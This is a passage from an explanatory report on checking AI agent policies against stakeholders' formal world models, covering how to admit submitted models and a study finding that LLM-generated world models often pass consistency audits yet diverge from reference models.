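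The new thesis adds an interest in bargaining where information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete, which is still uncertainty about values. Other parts of the programme would be more useful to parties with different beliefs. Its theory teams are developing ways to represent both ordinary probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify a single probability. Its planned database would let AI agents keep separate branches of their work and, when two branches conflict, identify the constraint that merging them would break. Stakeholders could use the same tool to keep two versions of a world model and find where they disagree. For scientific models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may need to check for consistency instead of correctness.

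### Which models to admit

In all-model checking, anyone who can submit a world model can veto a policy by submitting one in which the policy always ends in disaster. Own-model checking limits the damage because a party's model affects only its own requirement, but the party can still use that model to block the policy. Under mixture checking, each party can gain by exaggerating. The parties therefore need a standard for admitting models, but they usually have no true model of the world to compare the submitted ones with.

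Automatic checks are not enough to show that a world model is correct. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five large language models to turn written descriptions of situations into formal world models with several players. One set of descriptions covered nine simple games with reference models written by the researchers. Of 135 generated world models, 134 passed a strict audit of whether they would run and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The most common error was adding structure absent from the reference.

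The average agreement score was 0.37 out of 1. The score ignores differences in names and order, but it is not a direct measure of error, because a reasonable model can lower it merely by dividing the situation into finer or coarser states. Even so, the low score shows that passing a consistency check is weak evidence that two models will describe the same game in the same way.

Open-ended situations have no single correct world model. In one case, a robot is arranging seats for a company dinner at a private venue in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers them to sit apart. Two language models given this description produced differently structured world models. If stakeholders use different AI systems to write their world models, the software could create a dispute that doesn't reflect anything they believe.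 Each stakeholder should check that the world model represents their view before asking a verifier to use it.

Djaffal and colleagues propose that people read only the description and label each possible feature of a model as required, plausible or forbidden. Reviewers would reject a model for omitting a required feature or inventing one that the description does not support, but would not penalise it for a plausible choice. Stakeholders could use the same labels. They would then reject a model that left out the possibility of a storm from the south, but might accept as plausible both a model that gave it a probability of 0.5% and one that gave it 99.5%. The researchers have not yet run this review, so they do not know how often reviewers would agree on the labels. Stakeholders with a policy at stake would probably agree less often than neutral reviewers, and would do better to settle the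 labels before they learn which models would block the policy.
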